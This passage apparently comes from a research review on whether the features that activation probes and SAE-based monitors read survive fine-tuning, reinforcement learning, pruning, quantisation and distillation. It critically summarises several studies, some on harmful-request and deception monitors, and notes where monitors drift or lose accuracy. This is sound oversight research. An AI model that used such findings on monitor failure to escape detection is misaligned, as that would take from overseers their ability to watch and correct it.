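Abrahao tested a more direct form of the inequality on 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and it held for every pair. The median variance was 21 times the required minimum, so most of it must have other causes. The proof covers only choices between two tokens. Like the data processing inequality, it guarantees that a distinction is preserved only if the distinction affects the model's output.

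Collapse can change the layout of a feature even when the labels preserve the feature. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages in which each input had only one correct next token. In one language, each of the eight possible answers combined a colour with a shape, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square had anything in common.

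Early in training, the last layer grouped inputs by colour and shape. After 10,000 passes through the data, that structure had weakened and the eight answers were more evenly spaced. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the weakening. The original structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

In a fully collapsed version of this network, a linear probe trained on all eight answers could still separate red from blue perfectly. But a probe trained only on circles, using the direction from "blue circle" to "red circle", would score no better than chance on squares. The averages for "red square" and "blue square" are each equally similar to both circle averages, so the probe would give them the same score. The network still encodes colour, but the direction from blue to red is no longer the same for every shape.

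If this happened in a monitored model, a deception probe could work on the kinds of task in its training examples but fail on others. A new probe trained on examples from every kind of task would recover the feature, but overseers rarely have examples of every way a model might deceive. Zhao and colleagues caution that their networks, unlike most language models, were trained on the same examples thousands of times.

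## Does further training of a language model erase features or move them?

Further training usually moves a language model's features, and researchers can still read most of the ones they have tested by using a new probe. But some become fainter, and in one experiment a special training objective appears to have removed details the model didn't need for predicting text. Most of the features in these studies were common or useful to the model, so the results are less informative about rare ones.

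After general training on text, developers usually give a model supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences or rewards. They may later adapt it for a particular customer. If a monitor stops working after one of these rounds, its operators need to know whether a new probe would fix it.

### An objective that removes what its reader misses

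The clearest case of feature loss comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which examines the kind of translator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to turn activations into text and back. When the rebuilt activation differs from the original, a developer can improve the translator or train the language model so that its activations move closer to their reconstructions. Dingeto tried training the language model.

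The language models were small transformers with 8 layers and 256 dimensions, trained on 120,000 stories that all followed a template. Each story mentioned one of 20 names, one of 12 places and one of 12 objects. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time for the name and 8% for the place or object.

Pulling the activations towards their reconstructions made such details harder to read at every strength Dingeto tested, while perplexity stayed the same. New probes also lost accuracy, so Dingeto concludes that the information was erased and not just moved.

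A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation vector is (u, v) and the reconstruction recovers u but misses v, giving (u, 0). The squared distance between the two is v², so the new objective adds λv² to the loss, where λ is the strength of the pull. If the model's predictions don't depend on v, this term alone determines the gradient for v. Gradient descent acting directly on v with learning rate η then multiplies v by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With ηλ = 0.001, v falls to about 0.25% of its original size after 3,000 steps. A weaker pull also shrinks v toward zero, but more slowly.

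This term is a more selective regulariser than weight decay because it penalises only the part of the representation that the reader fails to recover. As v shrinks, a reconstructor trained alongside the model also has less chance of learning to recover it.

The unchanged perplexity is not very surprising, because most of the text came from the template and the models could already predict nearly every word, with a perplexity of only about 1.3. A place or object that the story never mentions again doesn't help them predict the rest. Even a name that returns later need not be stored at the point where Dingeto read the activations, because the model can retrieve it from where it first appeared when processing later tokens.

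The evidence for strict erasure is incomplete. Dingeto gives no accuracies for these runs, so it is unclear how close the new probes came to chance. The probes were linear, and a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. Dingeto lists strengths from 0 to 10 and reports collapse at all of them, although a strength of 0 should have had no effect. It is also unclear how far the details shrank relative to other variation, so it is safer to call them "too faint for a linear probe" than "erased".

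Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. The experiment shows that a poorly chosen objective can remove readable content without affecting perplexity, but not that fine-tuning normally does so.

### Probes that go out of date

In a second experiment, Dingeto continued training the models. Probes fitted beforehand fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps in all three models tested. That is a lot of further training for networks this small, since other runs in the same setting lasted 3,000 steps in total.

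The features were still there. Dingeto recovered them with the affine realignment described in the ordered test, using about 7,000 pairs of activation vectors, h from the old version of a model and h′ from the new. The map consists of a matrix A and a constant vector b, chosen to make

Σ ‖Ah′ᵢ + b − hᵢ‖²

as small as possible. Applying the old probes to the converted activations restored their original performance in all nine cases.

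This result rules out erasure. If the old probe computes the score w·h + c, then applying it to the converted activations gives

w·(Ah′ + b) + c = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·b + c).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new activations. If the probe works, the new network still represents the feature in a linearly readable form.

Only some of the nine cases involve further training. Three seem to be later checkpoints, and the other six seem to be pairs of models that Dingeto trained separately from different random starting points. The method therefore works even between networks that never shared weights, but the evidence about continued training comes from just three small models.

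Features drift because the training loss depends on the network's output, and many internal layouts can produce the same output. Suppose a layer stores a story's place and object as two numbers, p and o, and the next layer needs only p. If training changes the stored numbers to p + o and o, the next layer can still recover p by subtracting the second from the first. The output and the loss stay the same, so nothing pushes the network back to the old layout. But a frozen probe that reads the first number now receives a mixture of the two features.

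That change stretches the space as well as rotating it, and Dingeto found the same in practice, since rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost none of it, while maps covering 16 to 64 of the 256 directions recovered nearly all of it. These comparisons used only one later checkpoint and two pairs of separately trained models.

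The developer also has to keep the old model to produce the pairs for realignment, and wider layers need more pairs. With 4,096 dimensions, each output of the map has 4,097 unknowns, so fitting the map takes at least 4,097 pairs even if the data has no noise.

### Drift in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found similar drift in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models already trained to follow instructions. Duan trained linear probes at six layers to detect four properties of a prompt, then fine-tuned the models and applied the same probes again. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small low-rank correction to them. Each run aimed for general instruction following, safer refusals or the removal of personal information from text.

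Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median drop in AUC was 0.037, but 43% of probes dropped by at least 0.05, and about 14% ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

The damage depended heavily on the feature. Duan's published rates for each feature also include quantised models, which rarely had large losses. The table gives ranges because it is unclear which features those few losses affected.

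| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Probes losing at least 0.05 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 28–31% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.99 | 8–12% |

Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information, which may partly explain the result in the first row. Duan also suggests that a feature this narrow may lie along directions with little variance, which are easier to displace. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe. Some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals, and the probe in the last row got only slightly worse.

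When a monitor has to keep false alarms rare, a small fall in AUC can come with a large fall in the share of real cases it catches. Across all the updates, including quantisation, the median high-stakes probe lost 0.014 in AUC, but the share of real cases it caught at one false alarm per 100 innocent cases fell by about 12 percentage points. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030).

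Fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases where Duan tried them. In a separate set of tests, realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan's definition of "repaired" is generous, because a probe qualified if it regained half its loss or ended above 0.70. The scores are more convincing. Fine-tuning had lowered those of the personal-information probes by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so reshaping the activations does not by itself explain the recovery.

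For these four features, fine-tuning mostly caused drift. All four are properties of whole prompts, and the researchers could make plenty of examples of each. The affine map follows variance, so it might still miss a rarer or weaker feature, as noted in the ordered test.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training can also make a feature easier to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests how well models keep track of pairs of names and tasks. Each prompt lists several pairs, adds some distracting words and then asks for the task that goes with one name. The paper uses a linear probe to test whether the right answer can be read from the model's activations at the end of the question.

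The first column of figures shows how often OLMo-2-7B itself failed at each stage of its development.

| Stage | Failures in 400 trials | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After general training | 194 | 78.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 95.3% |
| After preference training | 49 | About the same |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 | About the same |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the improvement. It may have created a better representation of the pairs, or it may only have taught the model to retrieve the answer by the end of the question, where the probe reads it. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared checkpoints that other developers had released, so they cannot isolate the cause. The data behind their post-training figures is not yet public.

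Because the model needs this feature to answer the question, the result says little about features that matter only to an overseer.

Longer pretraining had a similar effect. In the Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, a probe at a fixed middle layer became more accurate as pretraining went on. It did not clearly improve in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The gap between the best layer and the last layer also widened during the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training, to about 32 percentage points, so a monitor that used only the last layer would have missed much of the gain.

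A version of Olmo-3-7B became worse at the pairs task during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in a probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which suggests the model still represented the answer but used it less well.

"No trend" is weak evidence here, because this series had only five usable checkpoints. With five points, a standard two-sided rank test finds a significant decline only if accuracy falls at every checkpoint. In another comparison during training on programming tasks, a refitted probe did get worse:

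| Probe | At the start | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.4% | 71.4% | −15.0 points |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 86.4% | 79.2% | −7.2 points |

Refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss, so drift probably explains much of the decline. The other half suggests that the feature also became harder to detect, at least for a linear probe trained on the available examples. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison doesn't cleanly separate movement from lost information. Even so, a score of 79.2% is far from what erasure would produce.

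### A direction that turns while the feature survives

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked directly at how far a feature's direction turns by comparing the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. Nabi gave both models 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions, roughly matched for length, and tried to use the activations to tell the two groups apart.

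Linear probes did this with 99.75% accuracy before reinforcement learning and 99.5% after. But the direction from the average factual question to the average maths problem had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle of the network.

Nabi fitted new probes to each version and did not report how well the old ones worked on the new version. We can estimate this roughly with the simple model of a feature with equal noise in every direction. In that model, an accuracy of 99.75% corresponds to a strength of a = 2.81. At a cosine of 0.45, the old probe's signal would fall to 1.27 and its accuracy to about 90%. At a cosine of 0.17, its accuracy would be about 69%.

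Training may not account for all of the change in direction. Several directions can separate two groups perfectly, and different fitting methods may produce different ones. Within the original model, the direction between the group averages and the direction a trained probe used had an average cosine of only 0.85. Some of the gap between 0.45 and 1 may therefore exist because more than one direction fits the data. Estimating the direction separately on two halves of the examples, using the same method, would show how much.

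The feature was also easy to preserve. A classifier that saw only the words in each question, with no access to the model, reached 96% accuracy. A network could hardly lose the distinction without also losing information about the words themselves. The finding is evidence of drift, but it offers little reassurance that a subtle feature, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, would survive.

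### Features that fade when nothing maintains them

Dingeto also found a case in which fresh probes failed after ordinary further training. An extra training objective had first made it easy to read from Pythia-160M's activations whether each of 64 common words occurred in the recent text, and which of them, if any, was eight tokens back. Dingeto then trained the model for 2,000 more steps on text alone, fitting new probes along the way. The two figures in each range are averages for two groups of words.

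| Further steps | AUC for recent words | AUC in a model without the extra objective | Accuracy for the word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 | 17% |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Each probe was new, so drift cannot explain the loss. The features had weakened almost to the level they would have had without the extra objective. Probe scores for words that the objective had never covered stayed at about 0.80 throughout.

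Weight decay probably didn't cause this loss. Dingeto lists a decay setting of 0.01 for this model's other training, and the learning rate here was 0.0001. If the same setting applied, decay shrank each weight by one part in a million per step, or about 0.2% over the whole run. The ordinary training updates must have rearranged the weights so that the words were no longer easy to read. Reducing weight decay would do little to prevent this kind of loss.

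The experiment is close to the case that should worry overseers, where one round of training creates a feature that the next round doesn't need. But the readability that was lost had come from a short, artificial round of training. A feature developed over a long pretraining run, and used by many of the model's other computations, might last much longer. The stable scores for the other words suggest this, though they come from a single run.

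### Fine-tuning through a bottleneck

Developers can also force a representation through fewer dimensions. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) inserted a narrow layer after the first layer of Llama2-7B-Chat, which normally uses 4,096 dimensions. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The paper gives the narrow layer's width as 2,048 alongside its results but as 64 in its list of training settings.

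In plots of the original model's activations, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. After fine-tuning with the bottleneck, these groups overlapped, but true and false statements remained separate, and so did positive and negative emotions. A second method, which compressed part of the attention calculation throughout the network, blurred all three distinctions. Teo and colleagues conclude that both methods disrupt the linear separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and that the model may encode the distinction nonlinearly instead.

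If further training erased the feature, a monitor that relied on a linear probe for harmful requests could stop working. But the evidence is a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, not the accuracy of a probe on all 4,096 dimensions. The feature may only have dropped out of those two directions, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.

The bottleneck model had not entirely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It refused 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones even while the researchers were interfering with its activations, so its activations must still have differed in some way between the two.

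Teo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect less linear separation. They use a bound on how well linear classifiers can fit random labels. The bound grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions lowers it by about 29%. But fitting random labels is much harder than finding a feature the model has learned to represent, and a feature needs only one dimension to be linearly readable.

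The plots also don't show how much of the change came from the bottleneck, because they compare the altered models with the original, which had none of the extra fine-tuning. Training new probes on all three models, and on a fourth fine-tuned in the same way without a bottleneck, would show whether the feature became weaker and whether the bottleneck was the cause.

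## Do pruning, quantisation and distillation damage the features that monitors read?

Rounding a language model's weights to 8 bits barely affects the features that researchers have tracked, but rounding them to 6 bits or fewer makes many of them less distinct. Pruning does much less harm when it considers both the model's activations and its weights. In distillation, a student network that starts from its teacher's weights can keep abilities that the teacher no longer shows, while one that starts from random weights mostly lacks them. Much of the evidence on pruning and quantisation comes from sparse autoencoders, which can't show whether a feature they miss has been erased, moved or weakened.

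### How each method changes a network

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. In the simplest version, round-to-nearest, the largest weight in a group sets the grid's spacing. If that weight is 0.31, the spacing is about 0.0024 at 8 bits, 0.01 at 6 bits and 0.044 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.017 then becomes 0.0171, 0.02 or 0. Removing one bit roughly doubles the typical error.

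Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on, and removes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

In distillation, the student may differ from its teacher in width and initial weights, so its internal representations need not resemble the teacher's at all.

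### Quantisation blurs features before it destroys them

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through a model before and after rounding its weights, and read both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two versions. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9. The table shows the results for the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

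| Bits per weight | Correlation above 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Below 0.5 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, about half the features no longer counted as survivors, but none fell below 0.5. Duan concludes that moderate rounding blurs features rather than destroying them. Tools such as GPTQ and AWQ round more carefully, so the 4-bit models that people use may keep more features than the last row suggests.

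At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features got worse, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. But the original Gemma model's perplexity was oddly high, at 459 when Duan split the text into short blocks and 46 with longer, overlapping ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 17.7 on the same collection of text for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but something in the set-up was probably making Gemma perform badly. Rounding may then have improved its perplexity by luck.

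The result for the small model Pythia-70M is less dramatic but doesn't have this problem. Quantising the model to 7 bits raised its perplexity by only 2.3%, but 13.7% of its features fell below 0.9.

The same correlation can correspond to very different monitor accuracies. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, and its values before and after rounding have a correlation of 0.5. If rounding added the same amount of Gaussian noise to every token, the feature would still be 5.8 standard deviations above the noise, and a monitor would catch 99.7% of cases at one false alarm per 1,000. If rounding instead set the feature to zero on some tokens and left it unchanged on the rest, the monitor would miss about three-quarters of the tokens where the feature should be active.

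The survival rate also depends on the threshold used. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, it is 80% at a threshold of 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95.

Feature survival also depended heavily on depth. The 62% is for activations after the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers. After the third layer of the same rounded model, 99.95% of features survived. At 5 bits, 38% survived after the fifth layer and 95% after the third. Part of the gap could come from the SAEs, since each layer has its own, but rounding errors should also build up as activations pass through more layers. A monitor for a heavily quantised model might work better at an earlier layer, provided the model has computed the feature by then.

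### Weak features suffer most

A feature's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma-2-2B quantised to 6 bits, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This fits the earlier account of faint features, since rounding adds error and a faint signal is more easily lost in it.

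Pruning harmed nearly the same features. Duan removed enough of Gemma's smallest weights, about 16%, to raise perplexity roughly as much as 6-bit rounding did. This left 61% of the features below 0.9, compared with 49% for rounding. The published overlap between the two groups implies that almost every feature that did not survive rounding also did not survive pruning. An overseer could therefore use a feature's strength in the original model to estimate its risk under either method.

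Duan counted only features active on more than one token in 1,000, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 features in Gemma's SAE. The results don't cover the other 9,240, which could well include the features that matter most for oversight.

### Do rare features survive pruning better?

Borobia and colleagues studied how a feature's frequency affects its survival. They pruned three models with 1 billion to 2 billion parameters and trained new TopK SAEs on the original and pruned versions. They counted a feature as surviving if a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other were each other's closest match and their directions were within about 45 degrees.

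| Model and pruning | Perplexity, before → after | All features surviving | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% magnitude | 64 → 333 | 52.1% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% Wanda | 64 → 822 | 66.9% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% Wanda | 64 → 34,020 | 30.6% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% magnitude | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% Wanda | 410 → 489 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
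| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% magnitude | 18 → 2,583 | 51.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% Wanda | 18 → 53 | 71.1% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every comparison, and rare features survived better than frequent ones. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share their weights with many others, which makes them easier to disrupt. They advise developers that rare safety-relevant features are much more likely to survive pruning.

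The third row gives us reason to doubt this result, which would otherwise be reassuring for oversight. A perplexity of 34,020 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among 34,020 tokens. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of such a model's rare features still work.

The matches may come from the SAEs rather than the models. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, fewer than 4% of latents matched. Paulo and Belrose, using a looser matching rule and a much larger SAE, found that 30% matched. Yet the SAEs for Gemma 3 and its pruned version matched on 67% of latents. A pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so these SAEs almost certainly had something else in common. The obvious candidate is their random starting weights. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0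 as the reference for these comparisons but do not say whether both SAEs started from the same weights.

A shared start would help rare latents most, because a TopK SAE updates a latent mainly when it is active. Suppose a latent starts as a direction of length 1, and training adds a change of length u that is unrelated between the two SAEs. The cosine between the final directions is then

1 / (1 + u²),

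which stays above 0.7 as long as u is less than 0.65. The two latents could have learned nothing in common and still match. The training text was also short, at 1.5 million tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 learned from only about 150 different tokens.

A simple check would be to train an SAE from the same starting weights on a different model of the same width. Any latents that matched those of the original SAE would do so mostly because of the shared starting weights. If these were mainly the rare ones, the finding would be an artefact.

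Some of the pattern may be real, because Duan also found that frequent features were more fragile. Duan used one frozen SAE throughout, so starting weights can't explain that result. But peak activation mattered more than frequency, and because the two are correlated, Duan warns against reading too much into the separate effect of rarity. Neither study gives evidence that a feature that is both rare and weak would survive.

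In the toy model of superposition, weight decay erased features in the opposite order, starting with rare ones. Both results could be correct, because weight decay acts throughout training, whereas these studies pruned each model once, after training.

### An ablation test that may have measured the wrong thing

Borobia and colleagues also asked whether the surviving features matter more to the model's predictions. They took the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, switched them off one at a time and measured the change in the next-token probabilities as a KL divergence (zero means no change). In the original Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The difference was at most 1.2% in every model, and they conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance.

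To switch off a latent, however, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that latent. Their SAEs left 36% to 41% of the variance in the original models unexplained, so the replacement would change the predictions even with every latent left on. Suppose the reconstruction error alone accounts for 0.690, a well-matched latent adds 0.005 and a poorly matched one adds 0.006. The totals would be 0.695 and 0.696, even though the poorly matched latent has a 20% larger effect.

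Reconstruction errors can be large enough to matter. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, measured a divergence of 0.114 from reconstruction alone, with an SAE that left only 13% of the variance unexplained. But with 64 of 9,216 latents active at a time, an average latent is active on fewer than two tokens in a 256-token prompt. Comparing each result with the predictions from the full reconstruction would remove the shared error. Without that comparison, the test provides little evidence about whether the lost features mattered.

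### Perturbation energy

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, offer a theory of why some pruning methods do less harm. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and pruning changes the weights by ΔW. The layer's output then shifts by ΔWx. The average squared length of this shift is the *perturbation energy*,

ε² = E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ),

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] records how large the inputs usually are and how they vary together. If vᵢ are the principal directions of the input and λᵢ is the average squared input along each, the same quantity is

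ε² = Σᵢ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖².

An error in the weights therefore does more harm along directions where the input is usually large.

Pruning changes the activations that a frozen SAE has to reconstruct, which also changes the SAE's output. Suppose pruning moves the activations by a root-mean-square distance of ε, and the SAE's output can move at most L times as far as its input. The root-mean-square reconstruction error then rises by at most (1 + L)ε. For a given SAE, only ε depends on the pruning method.

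For example, a unit might have weights of 0.3 and 0.5 on two uncorrelated inputs whose average squares are 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3, which gives an energy of 0.09 × 100 = 9. Wanda compares 0.3 × 10 = 3 with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and removes the 0.5, which gives an energy of only 0.25. If the two inputs were always equal, SparseGPT could replace the weights with 0 and 0.8 without changing the unit's output. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses all of it.

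Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with each method and tested frozen SAEs at every layer. In two of their tests, they switched off latents. For the "unwanted cue" test, they switched off the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and checked whether the classifier relied on the cue less. For the "single class" test, they switched off the latents for one class and checked whether this harmed only the probe for that class. Higher scores are better on both.

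| Pruning method | Perturbation energy, averages for early, middle and late layers | Variance explained | Unwanted cue | Single class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 47–57 | 79% | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 21–32 | 86% | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 21–27 | 85% | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning had about twice the energy of the other methods and did the most damage. The variance explained fell by only a tenth, but the single-class score fell by 71%, so individual latents can fail even when the average reconstruction is good.

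The theory doesn't explain everything in the table. SparseGPT had the lowest energy, but Wanda did at least as well on all three measures of SAE quality. The bound also holds only if a small change in an SAE's input can cause only a small change in its output. The public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B don't meet this condition, because their latents jump from zero to a minimum strength once their input crosses a threshold.

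Low perturbation energy also does not guarantee that a particular feature an overseer needs has survived. If a feature is present on one token in 1,000, with an activation of 1 each time, its mean squared activation is 0.001. Deleting a weight that acts only on this feature adds a thousandth as much energy as deleting an equal weight on a feature that is always present. A method that minimises energy should therefore remove rare features first, but Borobia and colleagues report the opposite. However, Wanda scores individual activations, and a rare feature may share neurons with more common features, which would protect some of its weights.

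### Which layers suffer most?

When Gupte and colleagues averaged all of their measures, they found the most damage in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, although perturbation energy was lowest there. They attribute this to errors that start in the early layers and accumulate along the residual connections. Duan's finding that an early layer of Pythia-70M was almost unharmed fits this explanation.

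If errors accumulate, though, the last layers should be damaged most, and on some measures they were. Under magnitude pruning, the variance explained fell by 11% in the middle layers and 13% in the late ones, and the single-class score fell by about 80% in both. The unwanted-cue score fell by 57% in the middle layers but 18% in the late ones. So the middle layers are not clearly the worst place for every monitor.

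Gupte and colleagues also tried pruning early layers less and later layers more, while keeping the average pruning rate the same. With half the weights removed, this schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 for Wanda and from 141 to 98 for SparseGPT. They give no SAE results for it, so it isn't clear how much it would help a monitor.

### What a frozen SAE cannot show

A frozen SAE can stop detecting a feature that a probe could still read perfectly. Suppose a latent switches on when its input exceeds 1, and a feature normally produces an input of 1.2. If pruning shrinks every activation by 20%, the input falls to 0.96 and the latent no longer switches on, even though the feature is as large relative to everything else as before.

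Training a new SAE on the pruned model is one way to look for features that have moved. Gupte and colleagues did this in 2025, after using Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma-2-2B. In the middle of the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations and the new one 88.3%. The new SAE's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions more than the original's did, with a divergence of 0.219 against 0.114. Gupte and colleagues conclude that developers may not need to retrain SAEs after pruning. Removing a quarter of the original SAE's weights also made almost no difference.

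The small gain from retraining suggests that pruning had not greatly rearranged the strongest features. It is not much evidence about weak ones, because both SAEs were trained to reconstruct variance. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the model works. When Borobia and colleagues applied a public SAE to Gemma 3 after Wanda had removed half the model's weights, the SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, even though the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020.

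Both papers by Gupte and colleagues used probes for named features, such as a word's first letter, but only to score the SAEs. None of these studies compares how accurately newly trained probes read a feature before and after compression, so they can't show whether compression moved the feature or weakened it. A new probe might recover much of the lost accuracy. Once the weights are rounded, the same input always produces the same error, so a new probe can learn to correct some of it, which it couldn't do if the error were random noise.

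The available probe results are more encouraging than the SAE results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, described in the previous section, quantisation rarely caused a large loss even for frozen probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and loaded the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, with 4-bit weights. Its probe had an AUC of 0.931, the highest of the four. The feature was plainly still readable, but without a 16-bit version for comparison, the result doesn't show whether quantisation lowered the AUC.

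Results from probes and SAE latents could differ without contradicting each other. A probe for harmful requests detects a common and fairly obvious property by combining evidence from thousands of activations. Many SAE latents are much weaker, and Duan's threshold of 0.9 is strict.

### Probes that still work after distillation

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe would still work after distillation. Tsatsos tested four of the reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, R1. Each began with the weights of an ordinary pretrained model, so Tsatsos could train a probe on that model and apply it unchanged to the distilled model.

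The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" alongside "How can I kill a person?". On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.042.

The size of a turn is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. If the turn were the only change, and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a share of its signal equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. The measured share was 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos also measured 38 unrelated directions, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, and most turned by similar amounts.

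A probe's false-alarm rate can rise after distillation even if its AUC stays stable. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time on the original models and 38% to 68% of the time on the distilled ones. Operators would have to set new thresholds even if they kept the probes.

The students already had a representation of harmful requests before distillation began. These experiments therefore show that a network can keep its features while it learns from another model's outputs, but not that features passed from R1 to the students.

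### Can a student inherit what its teacher does not express?

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared students that learned the same outputs from different starting weights. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and a teacher of the same design on English alone. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's predictions on English and Korean text almost exactly.

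The researchers then trained both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that began as the bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean, so matching the teacher's outputs had hidden the ability without removing it. The student that began with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The results were the same for arithmetic, when a model that could multiply and divide replaced the bilingual model and the teacher could only add and subtract.

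The result also mostly held when the researchers had suppressed the teacher's Korean with ordinary unlearning methods, which leave the ability inside the model. A student with random starting weights copied the teacher's behaviour but was much slower to relearn Korean, apparently because it had received little of the hidden ability.

Lee and colleagues then tried starting points in between, by mixing the suppressed model's weights θ with random noise N:

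(1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here α sets how much of the original to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, distillation from this starting point made relearning as slow as in a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train such a model. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. This resembles one very large step of weight decay, followed by training that restores only what appears in the teacher's outputs.

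Relearning speed is indirect evidence about features. A network might learn Korean faster because it kept Korean features, or because it kept general mechanisms that also help with Korean. Training new probes for Korean grammar on both students would help distinguish these explanations.

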